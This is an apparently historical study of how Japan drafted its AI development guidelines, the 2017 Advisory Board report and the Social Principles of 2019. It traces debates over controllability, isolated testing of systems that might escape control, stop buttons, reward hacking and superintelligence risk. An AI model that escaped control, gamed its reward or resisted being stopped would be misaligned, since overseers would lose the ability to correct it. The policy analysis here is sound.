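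The words "by humans" had been dropped from the controllability principle by December 2016, possibly by accident. The secretariat quoted the 2016 principle twice in the issues paper, once with the words and once without. The omission still mattered because the secretariat now proposed that "other trustworthy AI" could supervise a system in place of a person, and supervision by machines alone would hardly have satisfied the longer wording.

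Isolated testing was the most demanding proposal in the issues paper. If loss of control seemed likely, or its likelihood was unknown, the developer would have to experiment on the AI in a closed space with no connection to an outside network. The developer would assess the risk there and take steps to move the system safely into the open world, where unexpected things happen. The secretariat cited *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, as a source for this idea. The final comment still suggests experiments in a closed space, but it no longer singles out systems whose risk of loss of control seems high or is unknown.

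The published comment on controllability also omits several smaller points the secretariat had raised. The secretariat had proposed guidance on technical standards for emergency stops, and had asked how people should supervise an AI that improves itself or develops other AI. It had also listed "function creep", the risk that people use a system for a purpose its designers never considered. The comment's footnote kept the neighbouring example of reward hacking.

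The secretariat had already reduced its demands on transparency in December, before the public consultation. It explained that deep learning made judgements hard to trace, so developers should have to make them checkable only as far as was feasible. It kept the word "ensure" for inputs, outputs and communications, which were easier to record. Koichi Takahashi, a member of the drafting committee, had called for more transparency, listing source code among the things that should be transparent in every kind of AI. In the final text, the Conference left out communications and assured developers that they need not disclose source code.

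The order of the principles also changed. The secretariat wanted to add a ninth principle, collaboration between AI systems, and the Conference put it first. The secretariat had also considered starting with transparency and controllability, which would open the list with problems peculiar to AI. But people who quoted only the first few principles would then mention only risks. With collaboration first, they would also mention a benefit, which the secretariat thought more balanced. Hitoshi Mitomo, the Conference's vice-chair, similarly warned that too much emphasis on risk would make an unhappy impression.

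### Three ideas for making the principles work

The secretariat did not want to make the principles law, at least until harm became markedly more likely. It looked instead for ways to make good conduct pay, and suggested that the guidelines come with a recommendation to governments to consider three measures:

- Governments would attach conditions based on the principles when they bought AI or gave public money for AI research. The secretariat cited an American model, a White House proposal of October 2016 to review the terms of federal grants that paid for AI used in important decisions about individuals.
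- Developers could volunteer information about their AI to a neutral body of experts, which would assess whether it followed the principles and certify it.
- Users of certified AI would have less legal liability, or none, if it harmed someone. The law might, for example, treat them as not at fault for the failure.

Under the third measure, for example, a shop whose certified delivery robot injured a pedestrian could say that it had relied on the certificate. To ensure that the pedestrian was still compensated, the secretariat wanted the service provider or the developer to take on a suitable share of the liability, with insurance if necessary. This arrangement would give shops a reason to choose certified robots and developers a reason to seek certification.

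Under the scheme, a developer who sought certification might sell more robots but also have to pay for more accidents, so the result would depend on how the law divided the cost. A shop with no liability might also take less care. The secretariat left these details open, but it suggested tying insurance premiums to how well an AI followed the principles. It also wanted providers or developers to carry the burden of proof in court, whether or not the AI was certified, because they usually know much more about the system than an injured person does.

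Koichi Hori, the committee's technical adviser, contributed many of the ideas behind this plan. He wanted guidelines that would make money for the manufacturers who followed them, and a free market in which the better AI survived. The secretariat accepted that AI which ignored the principles would also be on sale, and thought this could help competition. Takehiro Ohya, another member, supported using the market but warned that people's choices could damage the rights of minorities. The secretariat therefore added that governments should consider laws, field by field, to protect human rights and other interests that nobody should trade away.

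All three ideas were still under discussion in January 2017, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications included them in a one-page summary for the experts. None is in the attachment to the guidelines that sets out what governments and others should do. According to the ministry's draft annual report of June 2017, governments should encourage dialogue and support AI research and AI developer communities, and developers and users should share good practice. The closest thing to certification is a request that standards bodies publish recommended models, which developers may follow without anyone checking the result.

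### Objections from industry and the public

In the first consultation, from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) invited comments on a revised version of the issues paper. Companies, academics and members of the public replied. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), which represents internet and other technology businesses, submitted an opinion that January. In a later submission on AI policy, it compared Japan's AI market, worth about 250 billion yen, with annual research spending of more than a trillion yen at Alibaba and about 2.5 trillion at Amazon. An association worried about such rivals would not have welcomed any extra work for Japanese developers.

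MIC put all the comments on its website and answered the main ones in a table that summarizes each comment without naming the commenter. One commenter wanted a clear definition of AI, because developers of ordinary software might otherwise hold back for fear that the guidelines applied to them. MIC replied that it had not defined AI because researchers disagreed on a definition, but that it would now provide one. A complaint about the burden on people who write only the software led MIC to confirm that the principles apply to whole systems.

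Some commenters and members of the Conference wanted the definition to cover only AI with human-level autonomy, which would have exempted every product then on sale. Others wanted to limit it to narrow AI with no autonomy, leaving out the machines that people feared most.

In the June report, the Conference explained what it had changed after the comments. The guidelines would now list matters for developers to attend to, rather than set standards for them to comply with, and developers would then account to users and others for what they had done. The Conference's promise not to hinder particular techniques also covered ways of working, such as agile development, in which programmers release and revise software in short cycles.

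Another influence was an international forum that MIC held at the University of Tokyo in March 2017. It included officials from the United States, Germany, France, Italy and the European Union, and speakers from the OECD and the Future of Life Institute. By MIC's account, the participants broadly agreed that a non-regulatory and non-binding approach was right. They also agreed that controllability was important, so they supported soft law but not necessarily softer wording.

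In a second consultation, from 14 June to 7 July, 総務省 asked for comments on the draft report and the guidelines. The phrase "pay attention to" was already in that draft, so the main softening cannot have been a response to this round. One commenter objected to the inclusion of AGI, which seemed too distant to need guidelines, and warned that covering it could restrict the freedom of research. The commenter wanted to leave the matter until the technology was clearer. Although 総務省 had already conceded on how much the guidelines demanded, it kept AGI within the definition in its reply.

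総務省 attached both sets of replies to the final report of 28 July.

### Was the softer text too soft?

Some members of the Conference had wanted stricter rules. Hori argued that people should take every available step to avoid losing control of AI. Toshio Iwamoto thought that once AI networks became part of society's infrastructure, only AI that met a certain standard should be allowed to connect to them, which would have turned the guidelines into something like a licensing requirement.

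The argument for softer wording began with the technical limits of 2017. Kazushi Kuze, a member of the drafting committee, said that transparency and controllability were difficult to guarantee, but that something had to be done. Nobody could fully explain the judgements of a large neural network, so a developer who promised to "ensure" an explanation would have had to give up deep learning or break the promise. Ohya added that it was unreasonable to demand of AI what people could not do, such as always deciding by ethical rules fixed in advance.

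Nobody knew how AI would develop, either. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, another member, wanted modest guidelines that settled the basic principles and left the details to later generations. A British parliamentary committee had also concluded in 2016 that it was too early to regulate AI comprehensively. The word "ensure" can have consequences even in a text without penalties, because a customer might write it into a contract, or a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does. Small companies would have found this risk hardest to bear.

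These are good reasons to relax the principle of transparency but weaker reasons to relax controllability, because the secretariat had already allowed for much of the difficulty in December. It proposed isolated tests only for systems that might escape control, and a developer can keep such a system off the network even if nobody can explain how it works. The flaw in the proposal was the word "uncertain", which could have covered almost any system that goes on learning, and the secretariat did not say who would decide when it applied. The Conference removed the condition altogether, although it could have narrowed it, for instance to systems able to modify themselves or control dangerous machinery.

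A duty to "pay attention to" something is also very hard to violate. A developer who finds that a robot's emergency stop works only half the time, and sells the robot anyway, has still paid attention to whether it can be stopped. The Conference's answer was accountability, since customers who heard about the emergency stop could refuse to buy. This can work when customers are well informed and are the people at risk, but it does little for a passer-by, who has no part in the purchase. The Conference had also weakened the accountability principle.

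Dropping the three incentives weakened the draft more than changing the verb did. Mild wording could still have influenced companies if public contracts, research grants or liability had depended on it. Governments could have tried procurement conditions on a small scale, without a new law for the whole industry. Politicians were already considering liability, since the European Parliament had asked the European Commission in February 2017 for legislation on liability for robots.

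However, the secretariat phrased nearly all the proposals in the issues paper as questions, and the incentives were only ideas for governments to study, so the Conference had no firm rules to repeal later. The strongest evidence of retreat is the comparison with Report 2016, in which the panel had used "ensure" in its own recommendations.

### What the G7 and the OECD did with the draft

The secretariat had followed its OECD model closely, planning to put the principles for developers in an annex and advice to governments in the main text. Susumu Hirano, who chaired the drafting committee, and Tatsuya Kurosaka, one of its members, presented the work at an OECD forum in November 2016. MIC reported to the OECD's committee on digital policy in May 2017. Delegates and OECD staff supported further discussion on both occasions, as did American participants at a meeting of Japanese and American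 businesses in April 2017, but this did not commit any of them to Japan's wording.

The G7 leaders met in Taormina, Italy, on 26 and 27 May 2017 and described AI mainly as a source of inclusive growth. In September, two months after the Conference had finished its draft, the G7 ministers for industry and communications met in Turin. In the passage on AI from their declaration, quoted in Tsuchiya (2018), they endorsed "human-centric" AI that would support innovation and help the digital economy grow. They also agreed that governments, companies and others would exchange views, and set out the plan in an annex. The G7 did not adopt Japan's guidelines. The quoted passage uses the human-centred language that Japan favoured, but it contains no principles for developers and does not mention control.

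The OECD did not adopt the draft unchanged either. After holding a conference on AI with MIC in Paris in October 2017, it wrote its own principles, which it adopted in its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. The G20 countries agreed on AI principles that June, under Japan's presidency. The OECD chose the form that MIC had hoped for, a recommendation to governments, and its principles share Japan's concern with transparency, security, safety and accountability. But other governments and groups were working on the same themes by then, so it is unclear how much came from Japan. The OECD did not include a separate principle on controllability, as every Japanese version had.

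The 2017 draft never became the international agreement that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had planned, and the word "draft" eventually fell out of use in Japan. MIC and METI called it the "AI Development Guidelines" in a March 2024 list.

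## The 2017 Advisory Board report on AI and human society

While MIC's Conference was drafting its guidelines for developers, a smaller council at the Cabinet Office, the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society, studied what AI would mean for the people who live and work with it. The board met six times, from 30 May 2016 to 20 January 2017, and set out its conclusions in the *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society*, dated 24 March 2017.

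The board's task came from the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan. In a passage that the Cabinet Office reproduced in slides of November 2016, the cabinet said that AI, genetic diagnosis and regenerative medicine would require society to make ethical and legal decisions. It wanted specialists from the humanities and the sciences to predict the benefits, costs and unintended uses of new technologies so that the government could consider suitable rules.

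Yuko Harayama, who presented Society 5.0 in London that November, chaired the twelve-member board. Four members worked with AI: Noriko Arai, Yutaka Matsuo, Kazuo Hashimoto of Waseda University, and Toru Nishikawa, head of the AI company Preferred Networks and the board's only business executive. The others were the labour lawyer Shinya Ouchi, the information lawyer Fumio Shimpo, the practising lawyer Izumi Hayashi, the economists Noriyuki Yanagawa and Masazumi Wakatabe, the education scholar Shoko Suzuki, and Arisa Ema, who studies how technology and society affect each other. Eight ministries and government offices, including MIC, sent observers.

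Yanagawa thought this mixture was the main reason to have the board. According to the minutes of the second meeting, he said that experts on a single ministry's panel had few chances to argue with people from other fields. Shimpo valued the board's informal status as a *kondankai*, or discussion group, which he thought had made such a wide-ranging study possible. He wanted readers to treat the report as the start of a debate, and it contains many more questions than recommendations.

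### From cases to common issues

The board started from concrete uses of AI because several members feared that an abstract discussion would lead nowhere. It worked in four steps:

1. It chose four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance) and conversation. It expected AI to affect daily life and business strongly in these fields, and also considered which industries were characteristic of Japan.
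2. For each field, it described technologies that people might soon use, such as self-driving cars or factory robots that learn a skilled worker's techniques.
3. It asked what each technology would mean under six heads: ethics, law, economy, education, society, and research and development.
4. It put the results in a table, with a column for each field and a row for each head, and looked along the rows for problems that recurred.

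The row on law included a self-driving car crash, a wrong diagnosis and a harmful mistake by a translation program. Each raised the question of who is responsible, which became one of the common issues.

Since the Human Genome Project, studies of a new technology's effects had usually covered ethics, law and society. The board added the economy because AI would change industry and work, education because schools would have to adapt, and research so that its conclusions would also apply to developers.

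To collect outside opinions, the board also asked for comments online, held a workshop with students and worked with Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. By January 2017 the museum had held 33 workshops with about 150 visitors, including children. Staff asked them to imagine life with AI ten years later, and their hopes and fears were about equal. Some of the visitors' worries were more personal than anything the experts had raised. One visitor thought it would be sad to visit home and be met at the station by a self-driving car instead of a parent.

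### A self-driving car under the six heads

The Cabinet Office sent foreign embassies an English summary of the board's work in January 2017, with the cases attached. One was a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on highways and in traffic jams. It would help older drivers whose eyesight and reactions had weakened, and could park safely if the driver became unable to drive. The board's questions covered much more than the failed handover that had worried MIC's panel:

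- Ethics: A boy runs into the road, and the car can only hit him or hit a telegraph pole and injure its driver, who is in their sixties. Who should decide what the car does, and should a machine ever do more than stop?
- Law: The car mistakes a new snack's packaging for a child and brakes suddenly. If this causes an accident, is the AI developer, the supplier of the data or the driver responsible? Does the Road Traffic Act need to change for people who control cars remotely?
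- Economy: Insurers set premiums by a driver's characteristics and experience. Can that system survive if software causes more accidents than drivers do?
- Education: Drivers must learn when to trust the car and when to take over, so that they neither rely on it too much nor reject it without reason.
- Society: May the state make old people, or people with dementia, use self-driving cars, or limit their licences to such cars? Can people who enjoy driving continue to drive?
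- Research and development: Engineers need to show drivers how reliable the system is at a given moment and prompt them to change the level of control. They also need ways to disconnect infected devices or stop automatic control quickly.

The six headings are useful because one problem can need several remedies. A safe handover, for example, depends on the driver's training as well as the design of the controls. But the method doesn't rank the remedies by importance, and the board left most of its own questions open. Shimpo said that the law could not determine whose life to sacrifice in an accident. He thought society first had to decide whether the state, the carmakers or the car's owner should make the rule.

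### Human judgment and hidden influence

The board expected AI to make quick, accurate decisions in more and more cases. AI could also help people avoid prejudice, although a footnote adds that a program may learn bias from its data. The board concluded that how much people leave to AI should depend on the circumstances and what is being decided. It did not list any decisions that people must keep for themselves, so a bank or a hospital could accept this advice without changing its practices.

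The board was more specific about AI that influences people without their knowledge. In one case, dating agencies keep sending a person advertisements because an AI system has inferred from the person's age, job, family history and purchases that they want a partner. The person had never thought so, but begins to wonder. The AI may have discovered a real wish or created a new one, and the person has no easy way to tell which.

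Matsuo and Hashimoto pointed out that ordinary advertising also influences people's feelings. The board accepted this, but noted that AI can tailor its message to each individual. AI also works inside other products, where users may not notice it. The board therefore wanted research on ways to show how much AI had contributed to a decision. It asked whether a conversational program should always identify itself as AI, but did not recommend a rule.

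### Liability and insurance

The board advised making responsibility for accidents clear at each level of automation and using insurance for risks that nobody can predict individually. It hoped this would also keep companies from abandoning useful products for fear of scandal. The board also wanted people to consider the risk of not using AI. For example, a patient might have recovered if a doctor had used an AI diagnosis.

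The minutes of the last meeting record a disagreement over what "insurance" meant. Hayashi thought both drivers and manufacturers might need it. Arai thought the issue was mainly manufacturers' liability, because a driver cannot know how the car's software works. She said two makers' cars might behave differently in the same situation because they had learned from different data. She added that compensation for a rare accident does not settle whether it was right to sell a car that could cause it. The final report leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory and who should pay, and treats society's acceptance of such accidents as a separate question for social scientists.

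Arai had also warned at the second meeting that AI could undermine insurance. People share the cost of illness or accidents because nobody knows who will be unlucky, and this arrangement might collapse if AI could predict who will be from a person's genes, family and education. The board was therefore relying on insurance to make AI acceptable, while AI might make some kinds of insurance impossible. The two positions are compatible, because insurance could still cover unpredictable accidents caused by AI even if AI predicted illnesses too well for people to share their cost. The report does not discuss the two positions together.

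In another case, a factory worker wears a powered suit that responds to electrical signals from the muscles. The suit follows a signal correctly, but the worker did not mean to move, and the movement kills a colleague. Legal responsibility usually depends on an intention or a careless act, and it is hard to find either here. The board thought that lawyers might eventually have to reconsider such basic concepts.

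### Jobs, skills and dependence

The board expected AI to change people's tasks more than to abolish work. It worried most about the transition, because unemployment and labour shortages could occur at the same time if displaced workers lacked the skills for the new jobs. It therefore recommended combining education policy with employment policy, and mentioned safety nets and a fair distribution of the profits from AI.

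Ouchi was almost certain that new technology would stop Japanese companies' traditional system of training their regular staff from working. He thought companies were too relaxed about the change and that the government should base its policy on a fairly pessimistic scenario. The final report asks companies to act quickly, but in a milder tone than he wanted.

The board recommended that schools concentrate on abilities that machines lacked, such as a deep understanding of meaning, imagination in new situations, and communication. This advice was based on what machine learning could do in 2017, and some of the examples are dated now that people routinely discuss unfamiliar problems with AI. The board also asked which skills children should still learn for the sake of their brains, even if a machine could do the work, and that question remains more relevant.

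Under the social heading, the board warned of new "social pathology", meaning dependence on AI, overconfidence in it, and excessive rejection of it. For example, people might grow too attached to a conversational program, or treat the narrow range of information that a program recommends as the whole truth. The board proposed addressing these problems with accurate information, dialogue and training.

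The Advisory Board also wanted to protect people's freedom not to use AI, but one example in its report shows how hard this could be. If most passengers switch to cheap ride-sharing, ordinary taxis may become scarce and expensive. An old person without a smartphone would still be formally free to avoid the new service but would have lost the affordable alternative.

### The limit to "current and near-future" AI

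In the January summary, the board said it had looked for issues "on the relationship between the current and near-future AI and human society". In the final report, it likewise limited itself to "AI technologies that exist or will be realized in the near future". The board used the term "AI technologies" because, in its view, complete AI did not yet exist. Arai welcomed this choice of words, since people might otherwise think machines were already intelligent.

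The board wanted a "realistic and concrete discussion" rather than one about "improbable concerns and unforeseeable future". Members had debated this limit at their second meeting. Arai argued that concrete examples would show companies that the government was dealing with the problems, making them less afraid to develop new products. She also feared that if the board stayed general, specialist panels in the ministries would later look at each problem too narrowly. Yanagawa added that even familiar technology raises many unsolved questions once it spreads through society.

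Shimpo accepted the limit but warned that if the board looked only at immediate problems, it could overlook more important ones or propose rules that would later prove unnecessary. Harayama replied that the board would start with the near future while keeping the longer term in mind.

The board never defined how long the "near future" was. Ouchi said he could foresee changes in employment five or six years ahead but hardly twenty. Arai thought the board could discuss roughly the next thirty years if it started from research already under way. At the last meeting, a government official working on self-driving cars spoke of 2030 as the stuff of dreams. By then, after complaints that the time frame was unclear, staff had made the wording more explicit but had not added a date.

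The board discussed AGI and superintelligence in a separate box titled "Will AI surpass human intelligence?" It argued that existing AI only carries out specific tasks that programmers give it, and that a machine could hardly set its own objective. It could not completely rule out a superintelligence that threatened humanity, but considered the probability "quite low over the coming decades". In support, it cited reports from the White House and Stanford University, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

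This evidence was better suited to calming readers than to setting a research agenda. The Stanford panel had found no "imminent" threat, which is weak evidence about later decades. A machine can also be dangerous without an objective of its own, as the paper-clip machine example in the paper by Matsuo's ethics committee had shown. The board also reported the opposite view, held by the Future of Life Institute, which wanted research on superintelligence to start immediately because the effects would be so great. The board concluded that a good debate should balance realism with attention to the worst case.

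### Keeping AI under control

In the section on research, the board called for technology that lets people "control the safety features" of AI and explains how a system reached its result, and for interfaces that return control smoothly from AI to a human, especially in an emergency. In a footnote, it listed MIC's eight principles of 2016, including controllability, but did not develop them. It did not discuss testing a system in isolation or what to do if a system resists being stopped. Harayama had raised the question of "off switches" in her London slides, which the Cabinet Office published, but the report does not use the term. University Journal Online overstated the section by summarising it as a call to keep AI from getting out of control.

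Hashimoto wanted to go further. At the last meeting he said that autonomous systems were more dangerous than a single AI decision, which was a fairly limited matter. An autonomous system would act on its own decisions, learn from the results and share its experience with other systems over the internet. It might then learn much faster than its designers had imagined, and people might no longer be able to trace what it did. He thought society needed research on how to build such systems into its institutions.

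Harayama thought the report already covered his concern. Arai replied that the board was dealing with the transparency of companies' products, and that companies could not reasonably answer for everything that might happen once those products became part of larger systems. She suggested leaving that to separate research. The final report lists "autonomous AI networking products" among the subjects the board had not covered.

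At the same meeting, Matsuo described a conference that the Future of Life Institute had just held in Asilomar, California. Many researchers there had discussed value alignment, a central problem of AI safety, which means getting a machine to act on human values. Psychologists had objected that people often don't behave according to the values they profess, so a machine could not simply learn values by watching them. The board's report, published two months later, mentions the conference only in a footnote, as an example of the institute's activities.

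### Was the limit justified?

The limit made the board's work more reliable and more useful to lawmakers. Its members could examine self-driving cars and medical programs that companies were already developing, and ask whether existing laws covered them. Legislators can act on specific questions, such as who pays when a self-driving car brakes for a snack packet. If the twelve members had spent their six meetings on superintelligence, they would probably have produced little more than a list of opinions.

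But the limit doesn't explain why the board also left out deliberate misuse, which was already possible in 2017. Ema had raised military and other harmful uses of civilian technology at the start, and Harayama admitted at the end that the board had not managed to include them. Matsuo recommended continuing the work from the standpoint of cybersecurity, where experts always assume that someone has bad intentions.

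The board's reasoning about schools is also an argument against a strict limit. It called children's education "especially urgent" because education takes time and AI was developing fast. The Future of Life Institute made much the same argument for starting early on the control of advanced AI. The two cases differ because a ministry knows roughly how to change a curriculum, while in 2017 nobody knew which research would make a superintelligence safe. That uncertainty was a good reason for the board not to recommend detailed rules, but it was also a reason to ask someone else to study the problem.

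No government council took on that task, but RISTEX, a public body that funds research on technology and society, ran an education ministry programme for research on problems that had not yet appeared. Its director, Jiro Kokuryo, told the board that the programme would last about six years. RISTEX chose 11 projects from 67 proposals in the first round. One was to write scenarios up to about 2040, and others dealt with well-being, health care and the concept of responsibility. Judging by the ministry's descriptions, none was mainly about losing control of AI. MIC's Conference kept AGI within the definition in its guidelines that summer, but did not examine it separately.

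Shimpo and Harayama hoped the board's discussions would continue elsewhere, and Ema and Matsuo joined the council that drafted the Social Principles. In May 2018 Nishikawa's company, Preferred Networks, urged the council to state exactly which systems it meant by "AI". The company treated AGI as a separate case because it was not yet clear whether AGI was technically possible.

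## How the Social Principles were drafted

Six ministries and offices jointly convened the council that Preferred Networks addressed, the Review Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI. It first met on 8 May 2018 and had until the end of March 2019 to write principles that Japan could bring to the G7 and the OECD. According to the minutes of the first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the council was to build on existing Japanese texts, including MIC's draft guidelines for developers.

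### The members

Osamu Sudoh, who chaired MIC's Conference, also chaired the Review Council. At least six other members had taken part in MIC's work: Susumu Hirano, Koichi Hori, Takehiro Ohya, Toshio Iwamoto, Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroshi Yamakawa. Sudoh and Hirano also represented Japan in the OECD's group of AI experts. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratories and was at the same time leading a Keidanren task force on AI principles for companies.

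The final member list in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has 25 people. Eleven of them held posts in companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan. The Japan Medical Association and a volunteer group that studies technology for old people had seats, but no trade union did. Many members had also sat on MIC's Conference, so the council did not have to start again, but those members were judging their own earlier ideas.

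At the first meeting, the members talked at least as much about industrial competition as about principles. Kitano compared Japan to a football team losing 5–0 away from home, and Matsuo said that principles would be pointless unless Japan won in industry. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi wanted principles that the United States and China could accept and that would not put Japan at a disadvantage. Ohya, a legal philosopher, agreed that Japan needed an advantage but said that other countries would ignore a proposal that openly asked for one. Hori thought the council should instead consider what was good for humanity and leave winning and losing aside.

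### Three meanings of "AI"

Hiroshi Maruyama drafted the statement that Preferred Networks submitted on 7 May, and his colleague Yusuke Doi presented it the next day. The company builds products with deep learning. It argued that people used "AI" for three different things, each with its own risks and benefits:

- Artificial general intelligence: a machine that can solve unfamiliar problems flexibly and creatively. The company called this a hypothesis.
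- Information systems in general: the company thought MIC's 2017 definition, software that changes its own outputs or programs during use, came close to this. Even a program for typing Japanese would qualify, because it reorders its suggestions according to what the user chose before.
- Statistical machine learning: systems that engineers build by training them on data, including deep learning. The company wanted specialists who understood the technique to discuss these.

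The company warned that conclusions about one kind of system could be wrong for another. Doi gave the example of Facebook's suspected influence on the American presidential election, which he wanted to keep separate from the problems of AI.

The company warned about using fiction to discuss AGI. A team at MIC had written a story about a family in the 2030s with a humanlike household robot. The company accepted that such assumptions had some use, but feared that stories were so easy to discuss that they would draw attention away from risks society could really face. It recommended specific scenarios instead.

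This is a fair criticism of stories in which the danger comes from a robot's personality. But appearing in a novel doesn't make a risk less real, and the company's own remedy, using specific scenarios, could also have been applied to AGI.

### From competition to wording

The council met eight times in 2018. In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of "Social Principles"*, M. Maruyama (2023) applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes of all eight sessions to trace the topics of each. (M. Maruyama is not Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks.) This method typically involves counting words and the words that appear near them, so that a researcher can compare meetings. A researcher can use the counts to see what members talked about, but not whose argument changed the text. The analysis also doesn't cover the public consultation, which came after the eight sessions.

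By the eighth session, on 13 December, the members had a full draft, which they had written themselves in small groups. At the session they went through it phrase by phrase. Sudoh had received new wording for one principle at three that morning and replied by about six.

Council members had become more careful after the *Nikkei* reported on its front page on 27 November that the principles would centre on making companies accountable, and mentioned legislation. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Sudoh denied this, saying that the principles would be non-binding and that neither the government nor the chairs intended anything else. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the council, concluded that the public would read any principle as a duty.

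Several passages changed as a result of the December discussion or shortly after it:

- The draft asked for explanations of how an AI system operates. Ohya and Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, thought this would be read as a demand to explain a system's inner workings, which Nakagawa considered impossible to do intelligibly. The final text asks instead what has been done to make sure that the results are appropriate.
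- The draft required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Shinichi Urakawa, an insurance executive, said that ordinary companies could then hardly build AI at all. Yutaka Kidawara, whose institute worked on speech recognition, asked whether he would have to cover every dialect. The final text requires fair treatment of people "under AI's design concept".
- The draft protected the rights guaranteed by the Constitution of Japan. Fukuoka preferred to refer simply to human rights, because a repressive state could hide behind its own constitution. The council chose "the Constitution and international standards".
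- Hiroshi Maruyama asked for a higher standard of knowledge from policymakers than from the general public. The final text says that they must have an accurate understanding of AI.

### How the definition became so broad

The final text treats AI as "highly complex information systems in general". This resembles one of the three meanings in the Preferred Networks statement, and the minutes show that Hiroshi Maruyama influenced the choice.

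Nakagawa recalled in February 2019 that an earlier version had focused on systems that change themselves by learning from data in their environment. Maruyama objected that this left out programs that improve by playing against themselves. In December he cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which learned without records of human games. He expected its technique to matter as much as machine learning from data.

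Kitano, who had discussed the definition with Maruyama by email, added two reasons: there was no agreed definition of AI, and AI usually works as one part of a larger system. He argued that if the principles covered only "AI", companies would waste time arguing that their products were something else.

But the council did not follow the main advice in the company's statement, which was that if it meant information systems in general, it should drop the vague word "AI" and write principles for information systems. The council kept the word and gave it the widest of the three meanings. This definition prevents anyone from escaping the principles through a technicality, but it gives no basis for setting stricter requirements for dangerous systems. A complicated payroll system now arguably falls under the same principles as an autonomous weapon or a future AGI.

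### The consultation of early 2019

The Cabinet Office invited comments on the draft from 15 January to 14 February 2019. It received 115 comments, 92 from ten companies and other organisations and 23 from eight individuals. Kitano chaired the council's discussion of them on 28 February. Most of the organisations supported the principles in general, and many commenters thought the definition of AI was too broad.

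Nakagawa admitted that the definition now covered everything. He saw a case for a text suited to the AI of the day, but thought the council had chosen to allow for future forms of AI. Urakawa suggested borrowing from a new European Union definition, based on "intelligent behaviour". The final text discusses the European definition, calls that phrase vague, and keeps the broad wording with a longer justification.

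BSA (2019), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Apple and IBM, sent eight recommendations with suggested wording. It preferred flexible principles to binding regulation and wanted precautions to depend on the risk of actual harm. A restaurant recommendation, for example, needs less explanation than a decision about a loan. Its main requests had mixed results:

| Request | Final text |
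|---|---|
| Say that not all AI increases the risk of using personal data | Included |
| Call for safeguards where AI could make harm to individuals more likely | Included |
| Require accuracy checks and personal control over data only where appropriate | Rejected: AI that uses personal data "should have" both |
| Ask for an assessment of how much explanation is suitable, not for an explanation as such | Explanations still expected, but case by case |
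| Soften the statement that AI cannot always handle rare events and attacks | Kept, for "currently available technologies" |
| Encourage governments to publish non-sensitive data in machine-readable form | Left out |

The statement about rare events remained because Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, defended it. He said that the original wording warned people against trusting AI beyond its abilities, and that the proposed change had weakened the warning. When discussing government data, the members feared committing the state to publishing everything it held.

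Other commenters won smaller changes. At Intel's request, the text now says that the five areas of social change it describes are equally important. JEITA and others got a passage added on international cooperation in governance. Companies that wanted explicit protection for trade secrets did not get it, because the council had never discussed the subject.

One individual proposed a new principle to address the danger that many copies of the same AI might react in the same way at the same moment and throw society into disorder. The companies had not raised this danger. Staff replied that the draft already covered it, but the draft did so only partly, by warning against depending on one or a few types of AI.

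### The stop button

The most important argument about control began when JEITA, an industry association, suggested leaving room for people to intervene in AI systems, depending on how mature the technology was and how much it affected society. Cabinet Office staff turned this into a sentence recommending designs that let people step in and make a judgement. Takao Nitta, the official responsible, mentioned that the EU's draft ethics guidelines had a similar idea, something like a stop button for when AI malfunctions.

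According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the February meeting, the members rejected the sentence. Nakagawa thought Europeans still saw AI as a tool that people could fully control, while the council had in mind a wider system that people would work with. Hori said that AI usually beat human pilots in research on avoiding aircraft collisions. The Medical Association's representative expected similar cases in medicine. Kitano argued that if an AI system had proved better than people, insisting on human intervention would mean accepting worse results and, in the end, avoidable deaths.

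These arguments are strong against having a person approve every decision, but much weaker against a stop button, which people need when a system no longer performs as it did in tests. An aircraft system that avoids collisions better than any pilot can still have a faulty sensor. JEITA's suggestion was also conditional, so it would not have required people to interfere with a reliable system.

Kitano briefly proposed a compromise, a separate point on designs that allow intervention in some circumstances, but nobody took it up. The final text says that people must decide for themselves how to use AI, but does not ask developers to make sure that people can stop an AI system. Hori's position is surprising because in the debate on MIC's guidelines he had wanted people to take every available step to avoid losing control of AI.

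### AGI in the minutes

Members discussed AGI only briefly at the first meeting. Doi said that discussions of it lacked precision and that any real threat from AI would probably take another form. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan thought it more important to prevent misuse than to keep AI from running out of control, and proposed a ban in principle on using AI in weapons. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher, warned that the technology of the day could not provide the controllability described in MIC's guidelines. Nakagawa was more worried about many AI systems interacting unpredictably, as trading programs do in sudden market crashes, and suggested using other AI to watch for danger.

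Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who runs the AI company Araya, was the only speaker to ask for work on the long term. He thought AI might one day become conscious. He complained that debates about the singularity usually turned into a question of belief, and wanted researchers to study which scenarios were possible and how likely they were. Preferred Networks had recommended something similar, but no one responded to Kanai's proposal in the open discussion that followed.

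AGI does not appear in the minutes of the December and February meetings. Yamakawa, who was working towards it, attended in December, but his recorded comment was about explaining more clearly what people should use AI for. When the Medical Association's representative asked what period the principles were meant for, Sudoh said the present and the next few years, and that later councils could revise them. So although the definition was broad enough to include AGI, the members had not written the principles with it in mind.

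### From expert advice to government policy

On 15 February 2019, the day after the consultation closed, the government replaced the Review Council with the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI. Sudoh and Kitano kept their posts. The new council was part of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of ministers under the chief cabinet secretary. The move was meant to make the principles the position of the whole government, which neither MIC's guidelines nor the Advisory Board's report had been.

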